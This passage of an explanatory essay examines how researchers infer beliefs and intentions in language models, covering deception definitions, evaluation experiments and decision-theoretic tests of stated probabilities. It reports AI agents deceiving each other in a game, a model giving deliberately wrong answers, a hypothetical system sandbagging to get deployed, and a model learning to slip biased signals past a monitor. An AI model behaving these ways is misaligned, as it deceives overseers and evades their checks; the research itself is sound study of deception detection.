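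Under the 2023 definition of deception, one agent deceives another about φ if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes φ, and the first agent doesn't believe φ. The weak signaller meets the intention condition because it defends to prevent an attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack whatever the signaller did, the signaller would retreat.

The signaller sees its own strength before choosing, but it defends whatever it sees. Because it doesn't respond to its strength, it counts as believing neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. A weak signaller can still deceive, because deception requires only that it not believe the falsehood. But one would expect signallers to believe what they have seen about their own strength. To identify these beliefs, an observer would need a different situation, such as one in which the opponent can't attack. Weak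 signallers would then retreat and strong ones would defend.

The definition is precise enough for a computer to apply. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks the conditions for deception in every setting of a game, and trained a signaller by trial and error. The signaller learned to defend when weak if there was no safeguard, and learned the best honest policy when the program blocked deceptive ones. This method works because the game is tiny and its rules are explicit. Nobody can list all the settings for a language model, so an experimenter has to run the model again with a different prompt to find out what it would have done.

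### A system that acts partly at random

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so one run per prompt isn't enough. In an invented example, an experimenter has each of four navigation agents plan a route 1,000 times after telling it that the bridge is open, 1,000 times after telling it that the bridge is closed, and 1,000 times after telling it nothing about the bridge. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent takes the bridge.

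| Invented agent | Told "open" | Told "closed" | Told nothing | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 4% | 94% | Believes the bridge is open |
| B | 95% | 4% | 5% | Believes the bridge is closed |
| C | 95% | 4% | 55% | Neither |
| D | 60% | 60% | 60% | Behaviour can't show |

With 1,000 runs for each message, the one-point gap between A's 94% and 95% is no bigger than we would expect from chance, but C's 40-point gap is far too big. D may know which bridges are open but choose its routes for the scenery, or it may ignore everything the experimenter tells it. To find out which, she would have to give D another decision, such as whether to warn a lorry driver.

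C's 55% could arise in two ways. C might be equally unsure in every run and choose more or less at random. Or, if it reasons in writing before choosing, it might conclude that the bridge is open in about half the runs and that it is closed in the other half. The average over runs would be about the same in both cases, so the experimenter would need to look at what else C does within each run.

How often a system acts on a proposition is also different from how probable it takes the proposition to be. With Ines's journey times, a system that had a degree of belief of 0.8 and always took the route it expected to be quicker would take the bridge every time. So the 55% figure doesn't imply a degree of belief of about 0.55.

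### The character-traits experiments

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a behaviourist account of language models, in which a model's traits are patterns in its outputs. A measure is a function that scores a batch of prompts and responses, such as the percentage of questions answered truthfully, and a trait is a particular score. A model exhibits the trait consistently on a range of prompts if its scores on repeated samples stay close to that value, measured by average squared distance. A character is a collection of traits. The researchers first demonstrated this approach by repeatedly sampling answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to LGBTQ people. GPT-4 expressed the least hostility and was the most consistent, while the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 were more hostile and less consistent.

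To study beliefs, they used 696 sets of three statements, such as "a bird has a wing", "a blackbird is a bird" and "a blackbird has a wing". GPT-4 judged 89.9% of the statements correctly, and when it affirmed the first two in a set, it affirmed the third 84.7% of the time. The best model, Claude Instant 1.2, scored 91.1% and 88.6% on the same measures. When the models denied the third statement but affirmed the second, they denied the first 79% to 90% of the time, doing well in the direction where Hase and colleagues' small models had failed. Accuracy alone again explains some of this, because many of the statements, such as that birds are woody plants, were plainly false. Across models, accuracy and coherence had a correlation of 0.83.

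This experiment didn't apply the causal test, since nobody told the models that blackbirds lack wings and checked what they did differently. The experiments on intention came closer. In one, a user struggling to save money asks for advice, and the model might choose to suggest a budget. The researchers then add that the user already has a budget and ask again. If the model switches to other suitable advice, they count it as having intended the user to make a budget. GPT-4 passed on 92% of the questions about helpfulness and 93% of those about harmlessness. GPT-3.5 passed on only 16% and 19%, but two worked examples in the prompt raised these scores to 71% and 87%, so it had probably been failing at the exercise rather than lacking good intentions. A model can pass only if the added fact changes its choice, so the score also indicates whether it acts on what it is told.

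The researchers also looked for unethical intentions, using 915 scenarios in which an underhand step would serve the user's goal. For example, the only suitable promotion might be to the boss's job, which the user could get by spreading rumours. In 27% of cases, GPT-4 chose the underhand step only when it served the goal. GPT-3.5 did so in 38%, and random choice would give 25%. No model did so consistently.

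The last two experiments tested whether traits stay stable during a conversation. A trait is *stationary* if the distribution of the model's scores stays the same throughout the conversation, and *reflective* if the model's expected score matches the score of the behaviour already in its context. Ward and colleagues filled the context with ten questions and answers, and varied how harmful or truthful the answers were. GPT-4's harmfulness was roughly stationary, while an older model, davinci, mirrored the harmfulness of the context. For truthfulness, average scores hardly changed, but GPT-4 became less consistent after untruthful answers. Given many more untruthful answers, GPT-4 began to mirror them, but the weaker models didn't. The researchers suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to detect the pattern.

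These models are all long out of date, but the distinction still matters for testing beliefs. A model that answers falsely after a run of false answers has received no new evidence about the question. It may be continuing the pattern while still believing the true answer, so a test of belief should keep the earlier conversation the same in every version of the prompt.

### Telling is not observing

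The definition concerns what a system would do if it *observed* a fact. An experimenter can usually only *tell* a language model the fact, and the model may not believe her. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who is convinced that his linesmen have taken bribes. When the linesmen correctly report that a player was onside, he discounts the report and rules the player offside. Someone who tested him by changing the linesmen's reports would find that his ruling stayed the same. She would conclude that his belief was unidentifiable, even though he firmly believes that the player was offside.

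A system that is sure of something creates the same difficulty. If someone tells a capable model that Paris is not the capital of France, it will probably behave as before. A crude version of the test, which requires the system to act differently when told the opposite, therefore misses its firmest beliefs. The definition still holds, because the system would change its behaviour if it really observed the contrary. But the experimenter needs evidence strong enough to produce that change, such as the thousands of invented documents that Slocum and colleagues used in training. An easier precaution is to send the message through a channel that the system already relies on, such as its traffic feed, and to check that it acts on other news from the same channel.

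*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) shows how much trust can matter. Its experiment put four AI agents in a simulated world with four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it. An agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. The game gives one agent the death room's location. That agent ended up alone with food in 91% of runs, while at least one of the other three entered the death room in 94%, so the models used the information when the game supplied it.

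The agents used the information much less when another agent supplied it. Even when the informed agent named the death room, at least one agent entered it in 81% of runs. Among agents that received an honest warning, 44% of those that voiced doubt about it went in, compared with 21% of the rest. An agent that believed the warning had no reason to enter, since even a crowded food room carries no penalty. But some of those that entered may have chosen before the warning reached them, because the game runs in real time and choices are final.

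The researchers then told all the agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without identifying that agent. The share of honest runs in which any agent entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. Greater trust could explain the drop, but the warnings also changed, as two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, now named the room in every run when they were the informed agent.

In another version, the researchers told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. This substantially changed the behaviour of only one of the eight models, Claude Opus 5, whose rate of deceptive behaviour fell from 100% to 76%. The other models may not have believed the statement, or they may have believed it and given it no weight in a game, and we can't tell which from their behaviour.

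### What else a message can do

A model may also treat a stated fact as part of a story and act on it only within that story. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examined prompts from MASK, the test for lying, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When asked who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. When the researchers said "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself, it almost always dropped the character.

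Yet the same model, Gemini, behaved differently when a prompt told it that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity, although strong contrary evidence could do so. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed Gemini's belief. A useful control would be to give a model the same fact once as information and once as an explicit pretence. If the model behaves the same way in both cases, including when the experimenter ends the pretence, its behaviour is poor evidence that it believed the plain statement.

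A model can also treat a message as an instruction. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt with a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user to make a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It may have believed the claim about the bioweapon, or it may have taken the prompt as a request to refuse in an unusual format.

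A system's response to a message can also depend on why it thinks the message was sent. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends causal models of games to agents that assign probabilities to the games they might be in. In the paper's example, a human who knows how capable an AI system is tests whether it reports this honestly, and will deploy it only if it does. The system mistakenly thinks the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and can't see them directly. It wants to be deployed, so it pretends to be weak, and the human rejects it. Someone who didn't account for this mistake might infer that the system wanted to avoid deployment.

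Even a trusted, literal message about the bridge also suggests that the bridge matters, so Agent C might take the bridge more often after any message that mentions it. The experimenter can check by telling C something irrelevant, such as that the bridge has two lanes. Suppose this raises how often C takes the bridge from 55% to 80%. Then 25 of the 40 points that she had credited to the news that the bridge was open could come from the mention alone, and she needs to compare 80% with 95%. A better design would mention the bridge in every version of the prompt and change only what the prompt says about it.

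### Belief without degrees

The definition doesn't capture degrees of belief, and none of these precautions fixes that. Accepting a proposition means acting as if certain of it, and a system either does this or doesn't. The opponent in the war game is only 90% confident that the signaller is strong, but under the definition it believes this as fully as if it had seen the proof.

The test gives strange results near the degree of belief at which a choice flips, which for Ines is 0.75. If her degree of belief that the bridge is open is 0.76, she takes it and counts as believing that it is open. At 0.74 she takes the tunnel, just as she would if she had seen a barrier, so she counts as believing that the bridge is closed, although she thinks it is probably open.

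If a friend asks her for her best guess, she will say "open". She would have said "closed" if she had seen a barrier, so judged by her answer, she believes that the bridge is open. The guarantee against contradictory beliefs therefore holds only within a single decision. She can also believe two things separately without believing that both are true. Suppose she thinks that each of two bridges has an independent 0.8 chance of being open. She would take a route that needed only one of them, but she would avoid a route that needed both, even with the same journey times, because the chance that both are open is only 0.64.

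One reply is that the definition was meant to capture acceptance, not confidence. Starace and colleagues use "acceptance" to mean acting as though a proposition is true, which they distinguish from having a mental belief. People accept propositions in this sense without being certain of them, and acceptance may be all that matters for some purposes, such as working out whether the opponent in the war game fell for a bluff.

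Friedl and colleagues, who include Ward and Everitt, go further and represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model with probabilities, drawing on theorems about recovering world models from behaviour. On their account, an honest answer is the one the agent finds most probable, so Ines is honest if she says "open" when her degree of belief that the bridge is open is 0.74. To learn that figure, however, an observer would need to see many of her choices and know what she wants. If roadworks slowed the tunnel from 30 minutes to 40, she would switch to the bridge at any degree of belief above 0.5. At 0.74, she would then stop counting as believing that the bridge is closed and start counting as believing that it is open, without having learned anything about the bridge.

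## Why one answer expresses several beliefs and goals at once

Ines's choice of route depends on both what she believes about the bridge and what is at stake. Giving an answer is also a choice, and it can depend on many more beliefs and goals.

Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's record into a clinic's language model and asks whether the patient needs a test for kidney disease. The model replies, "No, this patient need not be tested." It could give this answer even if it put the chance of disease at 30%, for any of the reasons in the table, though the nurse will probably conclude that it thinks the patient doesn't have the disease.

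| What else the answer depends on | How it could lead to "no" at a 30% chance of disease |
|---|---|
| The costs of error | The model thinks a needless test does as much harm as a missed case |
| What the question means | It takes "needs" to mean "must have under the clinic's rules" |
| What the asker wants | It thinks the nurse is short of test kits and wants to know who can wait |
| Whether the exchange is an exam | It thinks someone made up the record to examine it, and that the expected answer is no |
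| What answering will bring about | It expects a "no" to send the record to a doctor, who will examine the patient properly |

Most of these are beliefs too, about the nurse, the clinic or the purpose of the exchange.

Models seem able to suspect that they are being tested. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see various prompts from MASK, the test for lying, in real use. All the models except Gemma 3 judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. The question may have made them suspicious, so they might not have doubted the prompts if they hadn't been asked. A model that suspects it is being tested might give whatever answer it thinks the tester favours.

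The effects of answering matter because a belief about the patient's kidneys doesn't determine a reply on its own. Bennett argues that only beliefs about means and ends connect directly with both wants and behaviour. In his example, the animal's belief that a predator is nearby leads to a call only because the animal also thinks that calling will keep its companions safe. Likewise, if the model has a purpose in answering, its belief about the patient affects the answer only through a belief about what a yes or a no would achieve.

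### No belief has a behaviour of its own

This is Chisholm's objection to logical behaviourism again, known as the Chisholm-Geach objection because Peter Geach also raised it in 1957. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Gene believes it is going to rain but takes neither a raincoat nor an umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. The effect of a desire on behaviour depends on beliefs in the same way. In Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one in front of him only if he realises what it is, doesn't suspect a prank, and doesn't mind owing a favour.

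A behaviourist might try to include the missing desire in the definition. R. B. Braithwaite suggested in 1946 that someone believes a proposition if he acts in a way that tends to get him what he wants if the proposition is true, and doesn't if it is false. In a footnote in *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm gives the counterexample of people who have gone over Niagara Falls. They wanted to survive, and they believed, correctly, that the water at the bottom was deep. Going over the falls is a poor way to survive even if the water is deep, so by Braithwaite's definition they didn't believe it was. The obvious explanation is that they were wrong about something else, such as how much deep water would protect them. But a definition of belief that mentions their other beliefs is circular.

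Each repair to a behaviourist definition of expectation brings in another mental term, even though Chisholm thought expectation was the behaviourists' best hope because it is so simple. If Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes, a behaviourist might say only that he is in a bodily state that meeting her there would satisfy and missing her would disrupt. But Jones might meet her and take her for someone else, or go to the railway station thinking it was the bus terminal and be surprised to meet her. He might also not care much about his aunt. Repairing the definition means adding who Jones takes the woman to be, where he believes he is, and whom he is looking for.

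Even a statement such as "the water is deep", which seems to express a belief directly, shows what the speaker believes only if we assume what the speaker means by it. A. J. Ayer proposed that believing in unicorns consists partly in being disposed to utter sentences containing words that refer to unicorns. Chisholm replied that words refer to things only because of the attitudes of the people who use them. He imagines Karl, a German speaker, who sees a fox, takes it for a dog and says yes when asked "Hund?". If "Hund" meant whatever Karl says yes to, it would apply to this fox. To avoid that, we have to say that Karl uses the word for things he *believes* to be dogs. The nurse's conclusion about the model similarly assumes that the model uses "tested" to mean what she means by it.

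Even knowing everything a system is disposed to do would not be enough to determine its mental states. Block points out that pain combined with ordinary preferences can produce the same dispositions as no pain combined with an overwhelming desire to seem in pain. Hilary Putnam had earlier illustrated this with an imagined community of perfect actors who feel pain but have no tendency to show it.

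Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do in a system, reply by defining the states together, each by its relations to the others as well as to stimuli and behaviour. Believing that it will rain is then partly a disposition to take an umbrella *if one also wants to stay dry*. This answers the objection as it applies to definitions, but an observer who doesn't know whether Gene wants to stay dry still can't tell from his bare head what he believes about the weather.

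### Separating belief from desire by means of choices

The clinic's case shows how large the uncertainty can be. Let *B* be the benefit of testing a patient who has the disease, and *C* the loss from testing one who doesn't. A test has positive expected utility when *p*, the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If *B* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 10%, so a model that puts the chance of disease at 5% will refuse the test. If *B* equals *C*, the threshold is 50%, so a model that puts the chance at 30% will also refuse it. The nurse gets the same "no" from both models, even though the second puts the chance of disease six times as high as the first.

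Richard Bradley's *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (2004) describes this as the problem of untangling what beliefs and desires each contribute to choices. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to do it in the 1920s. He started with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference in itself to how good things are for the person, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose Ines prefers tea to coffee, but is indifferent between these two offers:

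- tea if the coin lands heads, coffee if it lands tails
- coffee if the coin lands heads, tea if it lands tails

Let *b* be her degree of belief in heads, and let *T* and *K* be the values she puts on tea and coffee. If she maximises expected utility, her indifference means that

*bT* + (1 − *b*)*K* = *bK* + (1 − *b*)*T*

which rearranges to (2*b* − 1)(*T* − *K*) = 0. She prefers tea, so *T* − *K* isn't zero and *b* must be 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the same derivation in general form. Nobody had to know how much she likes tea.

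We can now use the coin to measure her desires. On a scale where a holiday is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, a concert ticket is worth 0.5 if she is indifferent between it and a coin toss for the holiday. Further tosses give other values on the scale, which we can then use to measure her other beliefs. Suppose a dinner is worth 0.75, and she is indifferent between the dinner and a promise of the holiday if the bridge is open. Her degree of belief that the bridge is open is then 0.75. This assumes that she always maximises expected utility, and that the holiday is worth as much to her whether or not the bridge is open.

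In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known later version, which needs no neutral proposition. He considered a person's preferences among all possible acts, where an act is a list of what would happen in each state of the world. If someone would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another, Savage took this to mean that they think the first event more likely. He proved that if the preferences meet certain conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single set of probabilities. One condition is that changing the prize doesn't change which event the person prefers to bet on.

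But that set of probabilities is unique only if a prize has the same value in every state of the world. Suppose two models, A and B, receive points for their decisions about the patient. A's degree of belief that he is ill is 0.2, and a point matters four times as much to it if he is ill (a stake of 4) as if he is healthy (a stake of 1). B's degree of belief is 0.5, and its stake is 1.6 either way. Expected utility multiplies each degree of belief by the stake:

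| | If the patient is ill | If the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 |

When offered either 10 points if the patient is ill or 9 points if he is healthy, both models value the first bet at 8 and the second at 7.2. They will also agree about every other bet, because only the products of probability and value affect their choices. Savage's method assigns each of them a degree of belief of 0.5, which is wrong for A, and offering more bets won't correct the error.

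Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines it through the example of a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion, and a decision theorist tries to infer it from his bets. In two versions of the story, he thinks she is equally likely to live or die, and his preferences satisfy all of Savage's conditions. In the first, he would enjoy money half as much if she died, and the theorist infers that he gives her a two-thirds chance of survival. In the second, he would not care about money if she died, so he has no reason to bet on her death, and the theorist infers that he is certain she will live.

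Other reactions to her death do show up in his bets. Suppose her death would make him cautious, so that money would then be worth its square root to him instead of its face value. He can bet on her death, which he gives a probability of 0.5, or on an event that can happen only if she lives, which he gives a probability of 0.1. With a prize of 100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he appears to think the rarer event is more likely. With a prize of 9, the bet on her death is worth 1.5 and the other is worth 0.9, so he appears to think the opposite. The decision theorist can at least see from this reversal that something has gone wrong, but there is nothing irrational about the surgeon, and his degrees of belief are definite.

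Baccelli concludes that without an assumption about utility, if someone cares which way a bet on an event goes, it follows only that he gives the event a probability above zero. Ramsey's method doesn't solve the problem either. All these methods also assume that the person is trying to profit from how the world goes without changing it. An answer from the clinic's model may change what happens to the patient, so it isn't a bet of this kind.

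### Changing one thing at a time

Baccelli argues that any full solution needs evidence beyond actual choices. He examines Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's approach, which adds hypothetical preferences, such as what the surgeon would prefer if his wife's chance of survival were a given figure. The surgeon can only try to imagine this, but with a language model, an experimenter can put the figure in the prompt and run the model again.

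Telling both models the chance of disease would distinguish A from B. Suppose the prompt says that a needless test loses one point and a missed case loses *r* points. With no figure for the chance of disease, both models switch to testing when *r* passes 1. The experimenter then tells each model that the chance is 0.5. B still switches at 1, but A now switches at 0.25, because it counts each point four times as heavily when the patient is ill. She can use this weighting to work out A's own degree of belief, *p*, from its original choices. At the original switch, *p* × 4 × 1 must equal 1 − *p*, so *p* is 0.2. If she had varied only the stated penalties, as some experiments do, she would have recorded 0.5.

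The calculation assumes that A believes the figure, and that hearing it doesn't alter how much A cares about ill patients. It also assumes that the new sentence changes nothing else. This is a strong assumption, because a sentence meant to change the model's goals may also change its beliefs. If an experimenter says that the test is free and harmless, intending to remove the downside of testing, the model may infer that the clinic wants more patients tested, or that this is an exam question about screening. If she raises the stated harm of a missed case to 19 times that of a needless test, the model may suspect that this patient is at special risk.

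She can check for some of these side effects. She might apply the same change to a patient who is obviously healthy, since a model that now recommends testing him too is probably responding to what it thinks the clinic wants. She might also estimate the same belief in other ways, for example by having the model decide who gets the last test kit. If several methods give about the same degree of belief, a side effect of one sentence is less likely to have produced the figure. However, she would not notice a bias that affects all the methods, such as an aversion to ordering tests.

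### Charity

Davidson imagined an interpreter with a similar problem, who knows neither what a speaker means nor what she believes. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter fills in the speaker's beliefs by assuming that she is mostly right and reasons fairly well.

The nurse could apply the same principle to the model. If the record suggests a 5% chance of disease, she assumes that the model also puts it at about 5%, and infers from the refusal that its threshold is higher. We can even use charity to choose between A and B, whose bets are identical. If the record suggests a 20% chance, we would choose A, because its belief fits the evidence and B's doesn't.

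Charity is least reliable, however, when the interpreter is trying to detect a false belief. If a model misreads a blood test and thinks the patient is almost certainly healthy, a charitable interpreter would conclude that it read the test correctly and cares little about missed cases. Bennett describes very young children as interpreting people in an extreme form of this way. On his account, a two-year-old predicts what someone will do from what that person wants and what *the child* believes about the world, whereas a five-year-old uses what she thinks the other person believes. Davidson's version of charity allows for mistakes, especially ones we can explain, such as those caused by a smudged figure in the record. But the interpreter has to judge which mistakes are natural, and she has had much more practice with people than with language models.

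Attributing beliefs to a system from its behaviour seems to require some assumption about rationality. In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder observes that any behaviour makes sense given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. Saying that a system believes something is therefore useful only relative to a standard for what a rational agent would believe and do in its place. Wilder finds this frustrating, because people never fully meet such standards and it isn't obvious that language models should be expected to. But an explicit standard lets us make precise predictions that a system's behaviour can contradict.

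Even good interpretations leave some questions about content open. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office without his keycard and says he left it at home. What he says and does would fit many more specific beliefs, such as that he left it on the bed, in a cupboard or in his coat pocket, and there may be no fact about exactly which of these he holds. This kind of underdetermination is usually harmless, and it matters much more whether the clinic's model thinks the patient is ill.

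### Stable desires, in animals and in models

Bennett wanted a principled way to prevent "uncontrollably free trade-offs" between the beliefs and the desires we attribute to an animal. His answer is that an animal's beliefs have to fit what it could have perceived, and that its desires stay much the same over time unless something observable, such as a large meal, changes them. If someone claims that the screaming animal wants to eat the eagle, we can check tomorrow whether it shows any interest in eating eagles. An animal whose basic desires changed quickly and without outward signs would be impossible to explain, but Bennett thinks that evolution has left no such animals.

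Experimenters can also produce the desire they need. Psychologists who studied learning in rats typically kept them below their normal weight, so they could assume that the rats were hungry and wanted the food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics argued that this hidden control of the rats' mental states explained much of the success of a psychology that claimed to do without mental states. Psychologists who experiment on people similarly assume that the volunteers understand the instructions and want to cooperate.

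It is much less clear what a language model wants. Smith and colleagues argue that knowing any two of belief, desire and action helps one to work out the third. In most situations, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what an animal wants, so its actions are evidence of its beliefs. Language models have no agreed list of drives, and researchers dispute whether they have any. One obvious candidate is doing well on the measure that training optimises, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal's goal is to spread its genes, which may explain how the animal evolved but isn't something it thinks about. An observer of a language model therefore often has only its action as evidence.

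In one of the paper's examples, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the final decision. Its trainers rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have thought these applicants were poor risks, as someone reading the summaries would naturally conclude. It may instead have been planning to get a signal past the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities, with no opinion about the applicants and no plan. Smith and colleagues think the habit more likely, because the training was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

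This is less of a problem in everyday use. Smith and colleagues point out that programmers constantly say things like "Gemini is getting confused because it *thinks*" the project uses one software tool when it actually uses another. The programmer corrects the prompt and the problem goes away. Such explanations work because the user has supplied the goal, and an assistant on a routine coding task usually behaves as if it shared that goal. They are less reliable when someone suspects that a model has its own aims, which is also when people most want to know whether it is lying.

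Context makes attribution harder still. One sentence asking a model to play a ruthless insurance manager may change what it appears to want, what it appears to believe about the patient, or both. A model isn't quite like Bennett's impossible animal, because the experimenter can read the whole prompt and remove the sentence. But she may not recognise which words matter. If the model stops refusing when she rewrites the patient's record in plainer English, the original wording may have made the disease seem less likely or made the exchange look like an exam.

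When people doubt what someone says, they can watch how he acts, but an observer can't easily do this with a model. A man who says the ice is safe and then walks around the pond shows that he doesn't believe it. Smith and colleagues observe that a model that only converses has no comparable actions to check against its words. If it says in one conversation that a patient is healthy and in another that he is probably ill, there is no special reason to treat either statement as its real opinion.

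They suggest that models working as agents may be easier to study, because they have more opportunities to do something that contradicts what they say. Suppose the clinic's model could order tests itself. If it told the nurse that the patient was fine and then quietly ordered a test, she would have good reason to doubt its statement. She still couldn't conclude that it thought the patient was probably ill, because a model with a 10% threshold for testing would also order the test if it put the chance of disease at 15%.

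## Testing whether one degree of belief explains many answers

The nurse could also ask the clinic's model how likely it is that the patient has kidney disease. An answer of 30% would be one more piece of behaviour to explain, and it may not directly report the model's degree of belief. Training may have taught the model to give cautious numbers, and the number may have little to do with how it selects patients for testing.

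Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, worked out what evidence would show that a model isn't acting on the probability it states. They asked for the probability in one run and for a decision about the same patient in a separate run, so neither answer could influence the other. They compared both answers with whether the patient was ill.

### When a decision reveals more than the stated number

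Suppose the model states 30% for each of 200 patients and recommends testing half of them. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| | Number of patients | Ill, if 30% is the belief the model acts on | Ill, if the model uses information that the 30% leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for testing | 100 | 30 | 45 |
| Not recommended | 100 | 30 | 15 |

If 30% sums up everything the model takes into account about each patient's chance of disease, then the patients it picks should be ill no more often than the others, apart from luck. If 45 of them are ill and only 15 of the others are, the model was relying on something about the disease that its stated probability didn't convey. The sufficiency test requires the action *a* and the truth θ to be independent given the stated probability *p*, which means that once we know *p*, learning *a* doesn't help us predict θ.

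The model can pass the test with an estimate that is sincere but wrong. If 50 patients in each group were ill, its estimate of 30% would be badly wrong, but its decisions would still add no information beyond that estimate.

It also doesn't require us to know what the model wants. The expected utility of an action is

*p* × *u*(*a*, ill) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*a*, healthy)

and the patient's record affects this only through *p*. Two patients with the same *p* therefore give the model the same expected utilities, whatever the function *u* is. A model that dreads missed cases will test more of the 200 patients than one that dreads needless tests, but neither has any reason to favour those who happen to be ill. The nurse couldn't interpret a single "no" without knowing the model's desires. The sufficiency test avoids this problem by comparing patients about whom the model supposedly has the same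 belief.

The model needn't maximise expected utility exactly, either. Yamin and colleagues consider agents that choose how often to take each action, *q*, so as to maximise

(sum over actions of *q* × expected utility) − *C*(*q*)

where *C* is a cost attached to some mixtures of actions. With one choice of *C*, the agent makes random errors, mostly when two options are almost equally good. With another, it avoids straying far from its default habits, much as developers often train language models to do. The sufficiency test also holds for people as prospect theory describes them, who weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities.

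The test does rely on one assumption, that the utility can depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, not on anything else in the record. Suppose a model sincerely gives every patient a 30% chance of being ill but prefers testing older people. If older patients are ill more often, its decisions will carry information about who is ill beyond that 30% estimate, and it will fail. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation because, if preferences could depend on the whole record, one could explain any behaviour by saying that the model likes doing whatever it does with that record. They also argue that no observation could distinguish a preference that tracks the disease from a belief about the disease.

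### Choices should move with the number

A model that ignored the records and produced its probabilities and decisions at random would pass the sufficiency test, because its decisions would contain no information about anyone's health. So Yamin and colleagues also require the model's choices to shift systematically as its stated probability rises.

With two actions this is simple, since the model should become steadily more likely to take one of them. Their models had three options, which were to diagnose the disease, to rule it out, or to defer. For each action, let *d* be how much better that action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy:

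*d* = *u*(*a*, ill) − *u*(*a*, healthy)

As *p* rises, the average *d* of the model's choices should rise too. Suppose *d* is 0 for ruling out the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. For patients with a *p* of 10%, an imaginary model rules out the disease 80% of the time, defers 15% and diagnoses it 5%, so the average *d* is 0.125. For patients with a *p* of 50%, the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%, and the average is 0.55.

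We don't know the real values of *d*, but the monotonicity test doesn't require them. The researchers sort the patients into five groups by stated probability, and a program searches for any values that would make the average rise from each group to the next. If none exist, no preferences of this kind could have produced the choices. This makes the test lenient. A model that diagnosed the disease *less* often as its stated probability rose could pass, because a preference for misdiagnosing people would produce that pattern.

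Yamin and colleagues prove that, if the conditions on *C* are relaxed slightly, a model's answers meet both requirements exactly when some near-rational agent with the stated probabilities as its beliefs could have behaved the same way. No stricter test is therefore possible with this kind of data without further assumptions about utility.

But a model could pass both tests without reporting its real degree of belief. Suppose it always states half the real figure, and recommends a diagnostic test when the real figure reaches 40%. An observer sees it start recommending the diagnostic test at a stated 20%, as an honest model would if it gave more weight to avoiding missed cases. The halved figures keep all the information in the real ones and rank the patients in the same order, so the model passes both tests. The tests also couldn't distinguish the two models from the previous section, whose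 different beliefs and state-dependent utilities led to identical bets. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used four diagnostic tasks. The cases for structural heart disease came from hospital records with electrocardiogram results, and those for diabetes came from a large US health survey. The other two tasks, on fever and colic in children, used cases drawn from probability models built by a paediatrics expert. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, on 200 cases per task with five repetitions. In the decision prompt, they asked the model whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a model as deferring if it said it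 couldn't decide.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers trained one statistical predictor to guess who was ill from the stated probability alone and another to guess from both the probability and the action.

| Model | Average cut in prediction error from adding the action | Tasks on which choices were strictly monotone |
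|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The gaps are small for the stronger models, but they average over very different tasks. Adding the action cut the error by 16% on average for heart disease but only 2% for fever. Even GPT-5 at high reasoning left out a noticeable amount about heart disease, since adding its action cut the error by 10%.

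Nine of the 16 combinations were strictly monotone, meaning the average *d* clearly rose whenever the mixture of choices changed. Six others, including all four models on diabetes, were compatible with choices that never moved in the wrong direction, but the data couldn't establish a rise at every step. Only Llama's choices on fever clearly moved in the wrong direction.

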